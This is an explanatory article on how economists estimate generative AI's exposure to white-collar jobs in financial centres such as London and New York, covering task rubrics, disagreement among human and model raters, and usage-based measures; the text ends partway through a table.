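# AI and job losses in financial centres: how occupational exposure is estimated and which white-collar jobs are at risk

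## What AI exposure means and why financial centres score high

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's work artificial intelligence could do or greatly speed up. Economists rate the activities that make up each occupation, then use the results to calculate exposure for industries and places. Recent estimates mostly concern generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text, code and images on request, and desk work scores highest in them. Financial centres, which are cities with a large cluster of banks, insurers, asset managers and the law, accounting, consulting and IT firms that serve them, therefore rank high. *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026), a working paper from the economics unit of the Greater London Authority (GLA), estimates that at least 46% of workers in London hold jobs in which generative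 AI could automate some of the tasks, against 38% in the UK as a whole.

Many factory towns lost jobs when machines and imports replaced much of what their workers did. If AI can do much office work, cities built on that work might lose jobs too. The exposure figure by itself can't be used to predict this, because it describes what the technology could do, and much has to happen before that leads to redundancies.

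### One clerk, six terms

Each morning, a reconciliation clerk at a London bank compares the bank's record of the previous day's trades and payments with the records of the brokers and other banks involved. Most entries match. When one doesn't, the clerk finds out why, contacts the other party, gets the entry corrected, and tells a supervisor about any old or large discrepancies. Each of these activities is a task. The occupation is the full set of these tasks, as described in an official classification, and it covers everyone who does roughly this job at any firm.

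A language model can match the entries in two statements with different formats and draft an email about any entry that doesn't match. These tasks count as exposed, so the occupation of the clerks who do them gets a high exposure score. The score doesn't depend on adoption, the actual use of AI at work, so it would be the same if no bank in London had bought the software. Adoption starts when a bank connects a model to its ledgers and its clerks begin to rely on it.

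The same software could augment the clerks, with each clearing, say, three times as many mismatches a day and keeping the job. It could also displace some of them, if the bank finds that four clerks using it can do the work of ten and dismisses the other six. The outcome depends on how much reconciling the bank needs and what its managers choose to do with the time saved.

The in-between case, in which the bank dismisses nobody but stops replacing clerks who leave, also matters a lot in practice. Dwan-O'Reilly lists slower recruitment and unfilled vacancies among the ways automation may show up. This isn't displacement in the strict sense, because no worker has lost a job, but the bank employs fewer clerks and people who would have applied miss out on those jobs.

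A high score can also overstate how much work a bank can hand over to AI. Dwan-O'Reilly stresses that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that much depends on whether the exposed tasks can be separated from the rest. Matching entries probably can be, but deciding whether a strange payment is a typing error or a fraud, and answering for the decision, is harder to separate from a person who knows the accounts. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the International Labour Organization (the UN agency for work), points out that exposure measures contain no information on relative wages, so they cannot show whether automating a task would be profitable. The brief treats the scores as a measure of technical susceptibility and warns against reading them as predictions of job loss.

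### How a technology changes the demand for labour

The standard way to think about what comes after adoption is the task framework that economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University set out before generative AI existed. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, treats production as a range of tasks, each done by either people or capital (machines and software). The tasks are ordered by how large an advantage people have in them. Machines can do the tasks up to a cut-off point, I, and only people can do the rest. Automation raises I, while inventing new kinds of work for people raises N, the upper end of the range. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of the tasks is N − I.

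This affects the demand for labour in three ways. When the cut-off moves, workers lose the tasks that machines take over (the displacement effect). Output also becomes cheaper, so firms can sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people do better than machines also increase the demand for labour, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

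The total wage bill equals the value that firms add multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation by itself raises value added and always lowers labour's share, so the wage bill can rise or fall. The bank may end up with more staff if cheaper reconciliation lets it cut its fees and win a lot of new trading. If clients never cared about that part of the fee, the bank has fewer clerks and little else changes.

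The productivity effect is proportional to the cost saving, so the technologies that harm employment most are those just good enough to replace people but not good enough to cut costs much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service, as it stood in 2019, as an example. The argument holds for a fixed set of tasks. A much better AI system saves more on each task but also takes over more tasks, and the framework does not determine which effect is larger.

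High pay also increases the potential savings from AI. Pay in New York's securities industry averaged $505,677 in 2024 including bonuses, according to state figures cited by Caproasia (2026). Software that did part of a highly paid analyst's work well could cut costs by far more than software that did part of a clerk's. These savings may not lead to new jobs, because firms may keep the gain as a higher markup instead of expanding, as Dwan-O'Reilly notes.

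New tasks have kept up with automation before. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation lowered US labour demand by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017 the figures were 0.7% for automation and 0.35% for new tasks. They inferred these effects from changes in each industry's labour share that factor prices could not explain, rather than by counting tasks. This method assumes competitive markets, so a rise in firms' market power could be mistaken for automation. Still, the estimates are a good reason not to assume that new jobs will replace those lost.

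The framework also doesn't account for where new jobs appear. When American farms mechanised, labour's share of farm value added fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, and much of the new demand for workers arose in industry. That demand supported employment nationally, but it would have done less for a county that only grew wheat. A city that specialises in finance has the same problem, because the new tasks may appear somewhere else.

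### Who works in a financial centre

A financial firm's front office consists of the bankers, brokers, fund managers and traders who deal with clients or markets, and the analysts who support them. Risk and compliance staff measure how much the firm could lose and check that it obeys the rules, including those against money laundering. Reconciliation clerks and other back-office staff process, record and check transactions. IT staff build and maintain the systems everyone else depends on. Financial firms also rely on outside solicitors to draft their contracts, accountants to audit their books and consultants to advise them.

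Official statistics count jobs by industry (what the employer does) or by occupation (what the worker does), and the two counts differ in finance. A vacancy in financial services may be for an equity analyst or a software engineer, as TheCityUK's *Another look at financial and related professional services labour demand* explains. If a bank moves its engineers to an outside supplier, the industry count shows fewer finance jobs and more IT jobs, even though the work is the same.

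London had 459,000 jobs in the finance and insurance industry in 2024, or 7.2% of its 6.4 million jobs, according to Chen (2026), in *London labour market projections (2024-based update)*. The National Careers Service's *Finance and Insurance* (2025) puts the sector at 7.1% of employee jobs in London, compared with 3.3% in England. Finance and professional services together account for 1.4 million London jobs, according to Rocks (2025), in *Finance and professional services jobs and skills*. About 80% of workers in the two sectors have degree-level qualifications, and only about 10% of the jobs are administrative or secretarial, so clerks are not typical of the workforce.

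The Square Mile, London's historic financial district, had 676,000 workers in 2024, with 225,000 jobs in financial services and 181,000 in professional services, according to the City of London Corporation's *The role of financial and professional services in the UK* (2026). Banking accounted for 69,000 jobs, fund management for 29,000 and insurance for 22,000. Law accounted for 55,000, management consultancy for 48,000 and accountancy for 26,000, so law and management consultancy together employed far more people there than banking did. The Office for National Statistics was due to update these local counts with 2025 results on 18 November 2026, but it cancelled the release to allow more quality checks, according to its page for the *Business Register and Employment Survey (BRES)*.

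The GLA (2026) reported that London had 6.5 million jobs in March 2026, and that the number of its residents on finance and insurance payrolls was 2.2% higher in April than a year earlier. Knowledge-intensive services, a wider group than finance, had 2.00 million jobs in the first quarter, down 1.2% on the year, according to GLA Economics' *London's Economic Outlook* (2026). Chen projects 522,000 finance jobs by 2050 for planning purposes, but the method extends past trends and does not model AI.

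The readily available official figure for New York is narrower. It covers only the securities industry, so comparing it with London's 459,000 doesn't show which city has the larger financial sector. The state comptroller counted about 198,200 securities workers in the city in 2025, slightly below the 2024 peak, Newsday (2026) reported. Revisions will probably turn the dip into a modest gain, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street bonuses climb to $246,900 in 2025*. Although it employs relatively few people, Wall Street accounted for 20.2% of the city's economic activity in 2024, WSHU (2026) reported.

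Financial centres have high exposure scores because of their mix of jobs. GLA Economics puts bookkeepers and clerical staff in the most exposed group, accountants and software developers one level down, and management consultants below them. Financial centres employ large numbers of all these workers. Older scores would have ranked these centres differently. The ILO brief reports a correlation with wages of −0.56 for the automation scores that Frey and Osborne published in 2017, so low-paid jobs looked most at risk. The correlation is +0.42 for the 2024 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks against the abilities of language models.

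### Where the task lists come from

Researchers usually take the tasks they rate from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database with over 900 occupations and about 20,000 task statements, which are short descriptions like "prepare financial reports". It also records the skills and abilities each occupation requires. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 core studies of AI's impact on work, 16 of which used O\*NET data in some way.

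Other countries classify jobs differently, so statisticians use the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) to compare jobs across countries. The UK and the US each have a system called the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), but the two are largely different. Researchers convert between classifications using a crosswalk, a table that matches occupations in one to those in another. Dwan-O'Reilly's London estimates take ILO ratings of roughly 30,000 tasks under the 2008 version of ISCO and apply them to British workers using a crosswalk to the UK's SOC.

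According to the ILO brief, O\*NET applies imperfectly to other countries because people with the same job title do different things in different places. The difference is probably small for a reconciliation clerk at a global bank, but may be larger for a solicitor, who shares legal work with barristers in a way that American lawyers don't. A more basic limitation is that all such lists describe jobs as they are now and can't include tasks that haven't been invented yet. Exposure scores therefore bear on displacement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, but don't capture reinstatement.

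Getting from the clerk's ledger to a claim about London's job losses takes five steps, each with assumptions of its own:

1. A person or a language model reads a task, such as comparing ledger entries with a bank statement, and labels it as exposed or not under a written rule.
2. Researchers combine the labels for all of the clerk's tasks into one score for the occupation, which means deciding how much each task counts.
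3. They multiply by headcount. The number of clerks, accountants, lawyers and others who work in the city turns occupation scores into a share of its workforce.
4. A forecaster turns that share into predicted losses by assuming how many firms will adopt AI, how much labour it will save them and how much more they will sell.
5. Payrolls and job advertisements show what employers did, and somebody then has to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, offshoring and an ordinary slowdown in hiring.

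## Rating tasks by what AI can do

An expert, an office worker or a language model may rate each task. The choice of rater and rating rule can affect whether the same bank appears to have only its clerks at risk or nearly all of its staff.

### Scores from before ChatGPT

In 2017, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published scores for whole occupations rather than tasks. They asked machine-learning experts which occupations machines could take over, kept the answers the experts were most confident about, and trained a statistical classifier on them. The classifier then estimated the probability of automation for each remaining occupation. According to the ILO brief, the experts assumed that machines would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine mental work, and office and administrative support was among the most exposed groups. In a bank, a reconciliation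 clerk would therefore score near the top and an investment analyst well below.

Michael Webb (2020) used patents instead of expert opinion. He picked out patents that mention AI techniques such as neural networks, extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. For example, if many AI patents were about detecting fraud, occupations that involve detecting fraud would score higher. Under this method, business and financial operations, the US occupational group that includes accountants and financial analysts, ranks among the most exposed. One weakness is that many patents never become products, and much of the AI software people use is unpatented.

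Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) based their index on the abilities a job needs. They used expert assessments of progress in AI applications, such as image recognition and language modelling. Online crowd workers judged how closely each application relates to each of 52 abilities in O\*NET, which range from inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities closely related to the applications that are improving. Finance professionals rank high because their work takes comprehension and reasoning, whether or not any AI product can do their specific tasks. The ILO brief reports that this index has a correlation of 0.54 with wages, the highest of the measures it compares. The figure for Webb's is 0.27.

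By the time well-paid jobs moved up the rankings, both AI and the question used to rate jobs had changed. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the Felten index and the later scores made with GPT-4 mostly measure how much thinking a job involves, not its exposure to AI, and that Webb's scores don't have this problem. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six sets of scores and found that they differ markedly for particular jobs. In all the sets published since 2020, though, exposure tends to rise with pay and with the complexity of the work.

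### The halving test

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set out the rubric, or written labelling rule, behind most current scores. (A journal version followed in 2024, so other studies often give that date.) The rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and the most powerful OpenAI language model of the day. The model takes in and produces text only, can handle about 2,000 words of context, and has no facts from the past year unless the worker supplies them. The rater then chooses one of four labels:

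- E0, no exposure: the model can't halve the time the task takes without a loss of quality, or the task requires a lot of human interaction.
- E1, direct exposure: the chat window alone lets the worker finish in half the time or less, at equal quality. Drafting and editing text, writing code, translating and summarising medium-length documents all fall here.
- E2, exposure through added software: the chat window isn't enough, but "it is easy to imagine" software built on the model that would halve the time. Such software might summarise long documents, look up recent facts or search a company's own files.
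- E3, exposure through images: the task gets significantly faster once the model can also read and create images, for instance to extract text from a PDF.

Equal quality means the person who receives the work wouldn't notice, or wouldn't care, that AI had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of what raters imagined. They count E3 tasks as E2 in all their analysis. Both labels describe integration-dependent exposure, a speed-up that needs software or data connections beyond a general-purpose AI system.

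The examples below apply the rubric to four tasks a financial analyst might do. The labels are illustrative and don't come from the published dataset.

| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write a one-page note on a company's results from its press release | E1 | The release fits within 2,000 words, and the work is summarising and drafting |
| Update a profit forecast from a 200-page annual report and the bank's own database | E2 | The report is too long for the model and the data are inside the bank, but software could deal with both |
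| Copy figures from scanned accounts into a spreadsheet | E3 | Someone, or something, has to read an image |
| Question a company's finance director in person about weak sales | E0 | The task depends on human interaction |

The E0 is the least certain of these ratings. One of the rubric's worked examples gives an E2 to negotiating purchases or contracts, because each side could write down its position and let a model resolve the dispute, though many people would have to agree to work that way. By the same reasoning, a rater could imagine software that sends the finance director written questions and analyses the answers. Eloundou and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks like this, where using AI would require several people to change their habits. They also had trouble with tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human judgement, and with tasks that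 other software already does.

A lot of finance work fits those descriptions. Investment fund managers, financial managers and car insurance appraisers are three of the five occupations whose scores varied most in the study. But when hypothetical software was counted, the human raters labelled every task of tax preparers and financial quantitative analysts as exposed, and GPT-4 labelled every task of accountants and auditors as exposed.

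Eloundou and colleagues deliberately leave augmentation and displacement undistinguished, so an E1 label doesn't settle what happens to the analyst.

### How far the first raters agreed

In the study, the researchers labelled activities that plainly needed physical work, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled most of the rest. These contractors knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which the paper lists as a basic limitation. GPT-4 separately labelled all 19,265 tasks then in the O\*NET database.

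They also usually labelled general activities without knowing which occupation each belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier, who has to hand over money in person, and an online merchant, who can email a receipt.

People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 about 81% of the time. But each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at the same rate would agree about 75% of the time. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task had any exposure at all 82% of the time, compared with only about 50% expected by chance, because those labels split roughly in half. The raters could largely tell exposed work from unexposed work, but they were much less able to agree on whether the chat window was enough or the worker would need extra software.

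About 15% of tasks had direct exposure. Including tasks that depended on imagined software that seemed possible to build raised the share to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's ratings. At least two thirds of the exposed tasks therefore depended on such software.

GPT-4's labels also changed when the researchers slightly reworded the prompt. It gave the same label, out of three, 76% of the time, and the average occupation's score fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

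### Asking workers first

The London estimates are based on ratings from the ILO, whose 2023 index relied mainly on GPT-4. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, the 2025 update, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) started the rating process with people who do the work.

The researchers began with the Polish classification of occupations, which lists 29,753 tasks, and drew a representative sample of 2,861. They surveyed 1,640 people, including workers from each of the broad ISCO groups, and collected 52,558 judgements of how far AI could automate these tasks, or about 18 per task. They then compared the workers' answers with a survey of international experts and held several rounds of Delphi-style discussion, in which experts see the group's views and can revise their own.

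The result was a set of agreed judgements about what AI can automate. In the last step, according to Aix-Marseille University, the researchers used these judgements to develop an AI assistant that predicts scores for the tasks in the international classification. *ILO Working Paper*, a note from the European University Institute, adds that several AI tools served as "impartial arbiters" where experts and workers disagreed.

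Workers rated just under a tenth of the tasks on the Polish list, so a solicitor's or an underwriter's score in the London figures may be based largely on a model's extrapolation from other people's answers about other tasks. Extrapolating from human judgements is still better grounded than prompting a model without them.

Workers aren't neutral judges either. They know what the job involves, but according to the ILO brief, they often misjudge what the technology can do, out of fear or unfamiliarity, so their answers may reflect how threatened they feel. Machine-learning experts know the technology but tend to be optimistic about it, and they may have no experience of the tasks they rate, such as reconciling a ledger.

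The ILO raters also scored tasks on their potential for automation rather than on time saved. Writing an analyst's results note could easily take half as long with AI and still get a middling automation score, because someone has to decide what the results mean for the share price.

### One rubric, several models

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested how much exposure scores depend on the model that does the rating. They gave the Eloundou rubric and O\*NET task descriptions to GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, changing only the model. They could also compare the results with the original GPT-4 scores.

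The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Northwestern University, Yin's own institution, reports in *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* that the share of occupations rated highly exposed varied even more, from 3% under one model to 51% under another. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* identifies Gemini as the model with the low estimates and Claude as the one with the high estimates.

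These two ranges are easy to confuse because both end at 51%. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an IZA World of Labor opinion piece, Yin gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. But those figures are almost certainly mean exposure, because the working paper's abstract reports a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure and 51 is about 3.6 times 14.

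The scores differ most for the kinds of jobs found in financial centres. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4 had scored economists as 10% exposed, while GPT-5 scored them at just over 50% and Claude at 80%. Accountants rank as highly exposed under Claude and much lower under Gemini. Claude also gave high scores to chief executives and factory supervisors, apparently because it treated managing people as something AI can do. Gemini scored the same jobs very low, and a chief executive's list of tasks isn't enough to tell which model is right.

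Yin and colleagues then ran the same employment analysis on each set of scores. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares employment changes in more exposed places or jobs with those in less exposed ones over the same period. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model produced the scores. For US counties, the estimate ranged from a statistically significant loss with one model's scores to a positive but statistically insignificant effect with another's.

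The opinion piece describes this as a switch from predicted losses to predicted gains, which slightly overstates the result, because the positive estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is still a problem that a researcher could find that AI eliminates jobs, or find no effect, depending on which model they choose to fill in the labels.

Asking a language model how capable language models are is also somewhat circular. Yin and colleagues regard the resulting biases as built into the design. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* goes further and describes exposure scores as conjecture rather than measurement. An alternative is to have the AI do the task and ask someone who knows the job to grade the result. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at the MIT FutureTech research group, collected more than 17,000 such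 evaluations from workers on over 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. They found that AI performance was already high in March 2026 and was improving across a wide range of tasks rather than in sudden jumps on a few.

### Which disagreements matter

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement between models. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, they had nine models rate 44 general work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups, and weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own jobs. In the revised version, which includes models from 2026, the rank correlation between any two models was between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 means an identical ordering.

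The levels, however, varied widely. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model did the rating. A headline such as "38% of jobs are highly exposed" would mostly reflect the choice of model. Raising the required time saving from a quarter to a half also cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4%, but barely changed the order of the jobs.

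Henseke and colleagues also worked out which changes to the rating process altered the ranking of the 1,100 combinations of activity and occupation. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that repeated ratings produce the same ranking.

| What changed between ratings | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (same model, same prompt) | 0.89–0.96 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
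| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.75 |
| Company that made the model | 0.76 |

Switching between two versions of Google's model lowered reliability as much as switching to another company's model. Averaging the nine models' ratings raised reliability to 0.96. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, reports similar reliability for exposure ratings, with 0.81 for a single model and at least 0.95 for the consensus of fourteen.

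These results are hard to reconcile with the Northwestern account, in which the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". The form of the question probably explains some of the difference. Under the Eloundou rubric, a rater must give each task a single label, so if AI saves around half the time on a task, a slightly different reading changes the label. Henseke and colleagues instead asked for probabilities across all four labels, so a borderline task gets a middling score. When they tried the original one-label format, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 with the same model's probability ratings, lower than for any pair of different models in the panel. The one-label ratings were also somewhat worse at predicting which workers reported using AI.

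Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) provide a second hint in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. They had three models score 17,951 O\*NET tasks on eight separate 1-to-10 scales, and the resulting occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 between models. Their tasks are as detailed as those in the NBER study, so fine detail alone doesn't prevent models from producing similar scores.

Some of that agreement comes from an easy distinction, however. The models first classified each task by whether it needed a physical body, and tasks that did got a score of zero. This removed 44% of the tasks, and the models' classifications matched about 94% of the time. Any two raters who can separate manual jobs from office jobs will produce similar rankings of the whole economy.

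In the British results too, the nine models produced similar broad rankings but different detailed ones. Workers in the two higher-skilled groups of occupations averaged 37 percentile points higher in exposure than those in the two lower-skilled groups, and the gap was at least 31 points in every model. But the two higher-skilled groups, which cover most people in a financial centre, were only four points apart, and two models reversed their order. Depending on the model, media professionals ranked from 1st to 15th out of 78 occupations, and IT professionals from 1st to 12th.

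The scores can support the claim that desk work is more exposed to AI than manual work, and therefore that the City of London is more exposed than a factory town. They are much weaker evidence of whether a bank's accountants are more exposed than its lawyers or analysts.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the models share. They were trained on much of the same commentary about which jobs AI threatens, and some of their agreement may come from that. Henseke and colleagues found that their index had almost the same correlation with the 2023 scores made by people (0.758) as with those made by GPT-4 (0.753). This suggests that the index doesn't only capture a bias peculiar to language models, but people read the commentary too, so they may share some of the models' errors.

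### Using 2023 scores in 2026

The ratings from 2023 are still widely used. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a paper on working conditions, uses GPT-4's labels as its main measure and the 2021 Felten index as its second. The AI company Cohere (2026) reports that the IMF and the OECD have cited the 2023 findings and that US Senate proposals have referred to them. Its researchers Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy work keeps relying on the old scores while newer methods circulate mostly among researchers. People who reuse the original paper's numbers often leave out the limits it acknowledged.

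Those limits are now out of date. General-purpose AI systems can read a 200-page report, pull text from a scan, search the web and work with a company's files. AI agents, which carry out multi-step work by operating software, can combine these steps. Of the analyst's four tasks, the forecast and the scanned accounts are rated E2 and E3 in a dataset from 2023 because raters then had to imagine the software these tasks needed. Both would probably count as direct exposure today.

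The estimate that 15% of tasks have direct exposure is therefore the most outdated. The estimate of 47% to 56%, which includes tasks exposed through software that was then hypothetical, is less outdated because much of that software now exists.

The rubric has also aged because it tests whether AI can halve the time a task takes, which was a reasonable question in 2023. A forecast is rated E1 whether an agent completes all of it or a chatbot helps the analyst finish it in half the time, though the two may have very different consequences for the number of analysts a bank needs. With imagined software included, GPT-4 had already labelled every task in 86 occupations as exposed, so the scores can't rank those occupations against one another. As AI gets better at office work, the halving test becomes less useful for measuring differences within an office.

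Rerunning the old rubric with a new model doesn't cleanly update the scores. The rubric tells the rater to consider the most powerful OpenAI model, which changes over time, but then describes the limits of one from early 2023. For newer models, these instructions conflict. GPT-5's scores were about twice as high as GPT-4's on average, and Yin attributes part of the increase to newer models having more information about what AI can do. Yet Gemini 2.5, also much newer than GPT-4, produced the lowest average of the three new raters. Henseke and colleagues found no general upward drift either. Average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.29 across three generations of Google's models, and it rose and then fell across OpenAI's. AI didn't become less capable in that time, so changes in these averages can't be used to measure its progress. Mouchel (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence,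 Not Model Priors*, argues for periodically reassessing scores against outside evidence of what AI systems can do.

People who use the old scores can argue that the ranking of jobs goes out of date more slowly than the scores themselves. If AI improves equally at all desk work, analysts, lawyers and clerks all become more exposed, but their order stays the same. A study that only compares more exposed jobs with less exposed ones would then lose little accuracy by using old scores.

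The British data partly support this. The 2023 scores have a correlation of about 0.75 with a British index made with models from 2024 to 2026, which is fairly high given that the two also differ in country, task list and threshold. But the same British index has a correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's scores from 2017. The order of jobs largely reversed because the technology people had in mind changed from one that handles routine work to one that handles language.

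It is still unclear whether agents will cause another reordering, but Tomei and Klein Teeselink offer an early test. They rated how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and receives a reward signal based on how well it did. Labs now use this method heavily to train agents, and start-ups build simulated workplaces with an email inbox and a web browser for them to practise in. The method works best when the result is easy to check and the setting is cheap to simulate, which is true of payroll and much less true of corporate strategy.

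Their ranking correlates strongly with the 2023 scores across the whole economy. The two differ much more once they set physical tasks aside, which is the comparison that matters inside a bank. Payroll clerks, tax preparers, credit clerks and insurance claims clerks are in the top ten of 894 occupations, with scores between 70 and 75 out of 100. Business and financial occupations as a group average 50, slightly below office and administrative support at 53. Chief executives, whom the 2023 scores rate as fairly exposed, rank much lower.

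The index measures how trainable a task is, so it doesn't show that agents can already do all of this work, and it isn't meant as a forecast of employment. Still, it suggests that the 2023 ranking is least reliable for comparing occupations within a financial centre. If developers train AI first on the tasks that are easiest to check, exposure would shift back towards the clerks whom Frey and Osborne's experts had picked out, and many of the professionals would be almost as exposed.

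## Rating tasks by how AI is used

Most of these scores are based on estimates by people or models of what a worker could do with AI. Since 2025, researchers have also built exposure scores from AI companies' records of what people ask their models to do. These records can show whether people use AI for a task that was rated as exposed. For example, the 2023 labels treat authorising drug refills as fully exposed. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) say they think this label is right, but they had not observed Anthropic's Claude doing the task. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result can stop people from using AI on work it could speed up, and banks face all three.

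### From a conversation to a score

Suppose a reconciliation clerk pastes two statements into Claude and asks which entries don't match. The conversation may end up in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of datasets and reports on how people use Claude. According to Anthropic (2026), the index covers Claude.ai, which captures use by consumers, and the company's API, which mostly captures use by businesses. (An API is a connection through which other software sends requests to the model.)

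Anthropic anonymises the transcripts and uses Claude to answer set questions about them, such as whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use (Anthropic, January 2026). A classifier also matches each conversation to the O\*NET task with the closest description.

The next step is to separate automation from augmentation. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over the task and adds little further input, either giving one instruction or making a loop of short corrections such as "make it more casual". Other work-related conversations, in which the user and Claude work on the problem together, count as augmentation.

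Massenkoff and McCrory combined data from August and November 2025 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. They call the result observed exposure. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write out the rule for a single task, which scores zero unless it meets two conditions:

- The records contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for it, or about 0.0025% of the traffic.
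- Its 2023 capability score is at least 0.5. Tasks labelled E1 have a score of 1, those labelled E2 or E3 have 0.5, and those labelled E0 have 0.

A task that meets both conditions gets 0.5 plus half of its automated share, so it scores 0.5 if people only use Claude as an assistant and 1 if they always hand the task over. The numbers below are invented to show how this works for a clerk with four tasks.

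| Task | Work uses | 2023 score | Automated share | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare ledger entries with a statement | 400 | 1 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Write to a broker about a mismatch | 2,000 | 1 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Summarise old discrepancies for a supervisor | 90 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Settle a disputed payment by phone | 300 | 0 | 40% | 0 |

The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes. If these four tasks took equal time, the clerk's occupation would score 0.35.

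Above 100 uses, the number of uses doesn't affect a task's score. The emails to brokers have five times as many uses as the ledger comparison but score lower because people hand over less of the work. The automated share also depends on which product people use. Anthropic found that a typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas a typical session in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, has a single human prompt. If clerks moved from a chat window to an agent, their observed exposure could rise even if their tasks stayed the same.

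### A filter from 2023

The phone call in the example scores zero despite 300 recorded uses, because a rater in 2023 judged that AI couldn't help with it. According to Steele and Cruz, about 44% of tasks fall below the 0.5 threshold, so their observed exposure is zero however often people use Claude for them.

Massenkoff and McCrory report that tasks rated as unexposed account for only 3% of Claude use, so excluding them has left out little so far. The low share also suggests that the 2023 raters were mostly right about where language models would be useful. But if agents take over work that seemed out of reach in 2023, the measure will miss it until somebody updates the labels, which Massenkoff and McCrory suggest doing.

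The filter also means observed exposure isn't an independent check on the capability scores. Mouchel and colleagues make this point about their own index, which they calibrate partly to Claude use.

### Where finance and office jobs rank

Computer programmers are the most exposed, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. For data entry keyers, who mainly read documents and type in their contents, the figure is 67%. Massenkoff and McCrory also name financial analysts among the most exposed occupations. Banks employ people in all four occupations, so their most exposed jobs include both back-office work and some of the better-paid positions.

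Most occupations score far lower, and Steele and Cruz put the average at 0.08. About 30% of US workers work in occupations that score zero, including cooks and bartenders. Even in computing and mathematical occupations, where the 2023 scores suggest that AI could help with 94% of the work, observed exposure is 33%.

Massenkoff and McCrory had to make several arbitrary choices, such as how many uses a task needs to count and how much less weight to give assistance than automation. They report that other reasonable choices barely change the ranking of occupations. The percentages depend more on these choices, since giving assistance full weight would raise many of them.

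They also compared the scores with official US employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The 2023 scores alone show no such relationship. The comparison offers modest support for the measure, because the projections are forecasts.

Massenkoff and McCrory planned to update the measure as new usage data came in. Anthropic has since published data from 2026, but its June report uses the existing measure and gives no new ranking. The report compares the scores with a survey in which about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were systematically higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the 2023 capability scores. The respondents were unusually keen users, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics,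 compared with 4% of US workers. Still, observed exposure would fall below users' estimates if Claude's records miss some of what AI can do.

### Microsoft's and Google's records

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used about 200,000 conversations between US users and Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the rest came from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down.

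The researchers had a model label each conversation with any of 332 general work activities, rather than match it to one occupation's task. They labelled the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If an analyst asks how to value a bond, the user's goal is to value the bond and the AI's action is to explain how. In 40% of conversations, no activity appeared in both sets of labels.

An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Its contribution to an occupation's score depends on how often Copilot completed the request, how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and how important the activity is to the job. The labels are fairly rough. Agreement between the model and human labellers was 0.40, and agreement among the humans was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

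| Occupational group | Applicability score |
|---|---|
| Information and record clerks | 0.33 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
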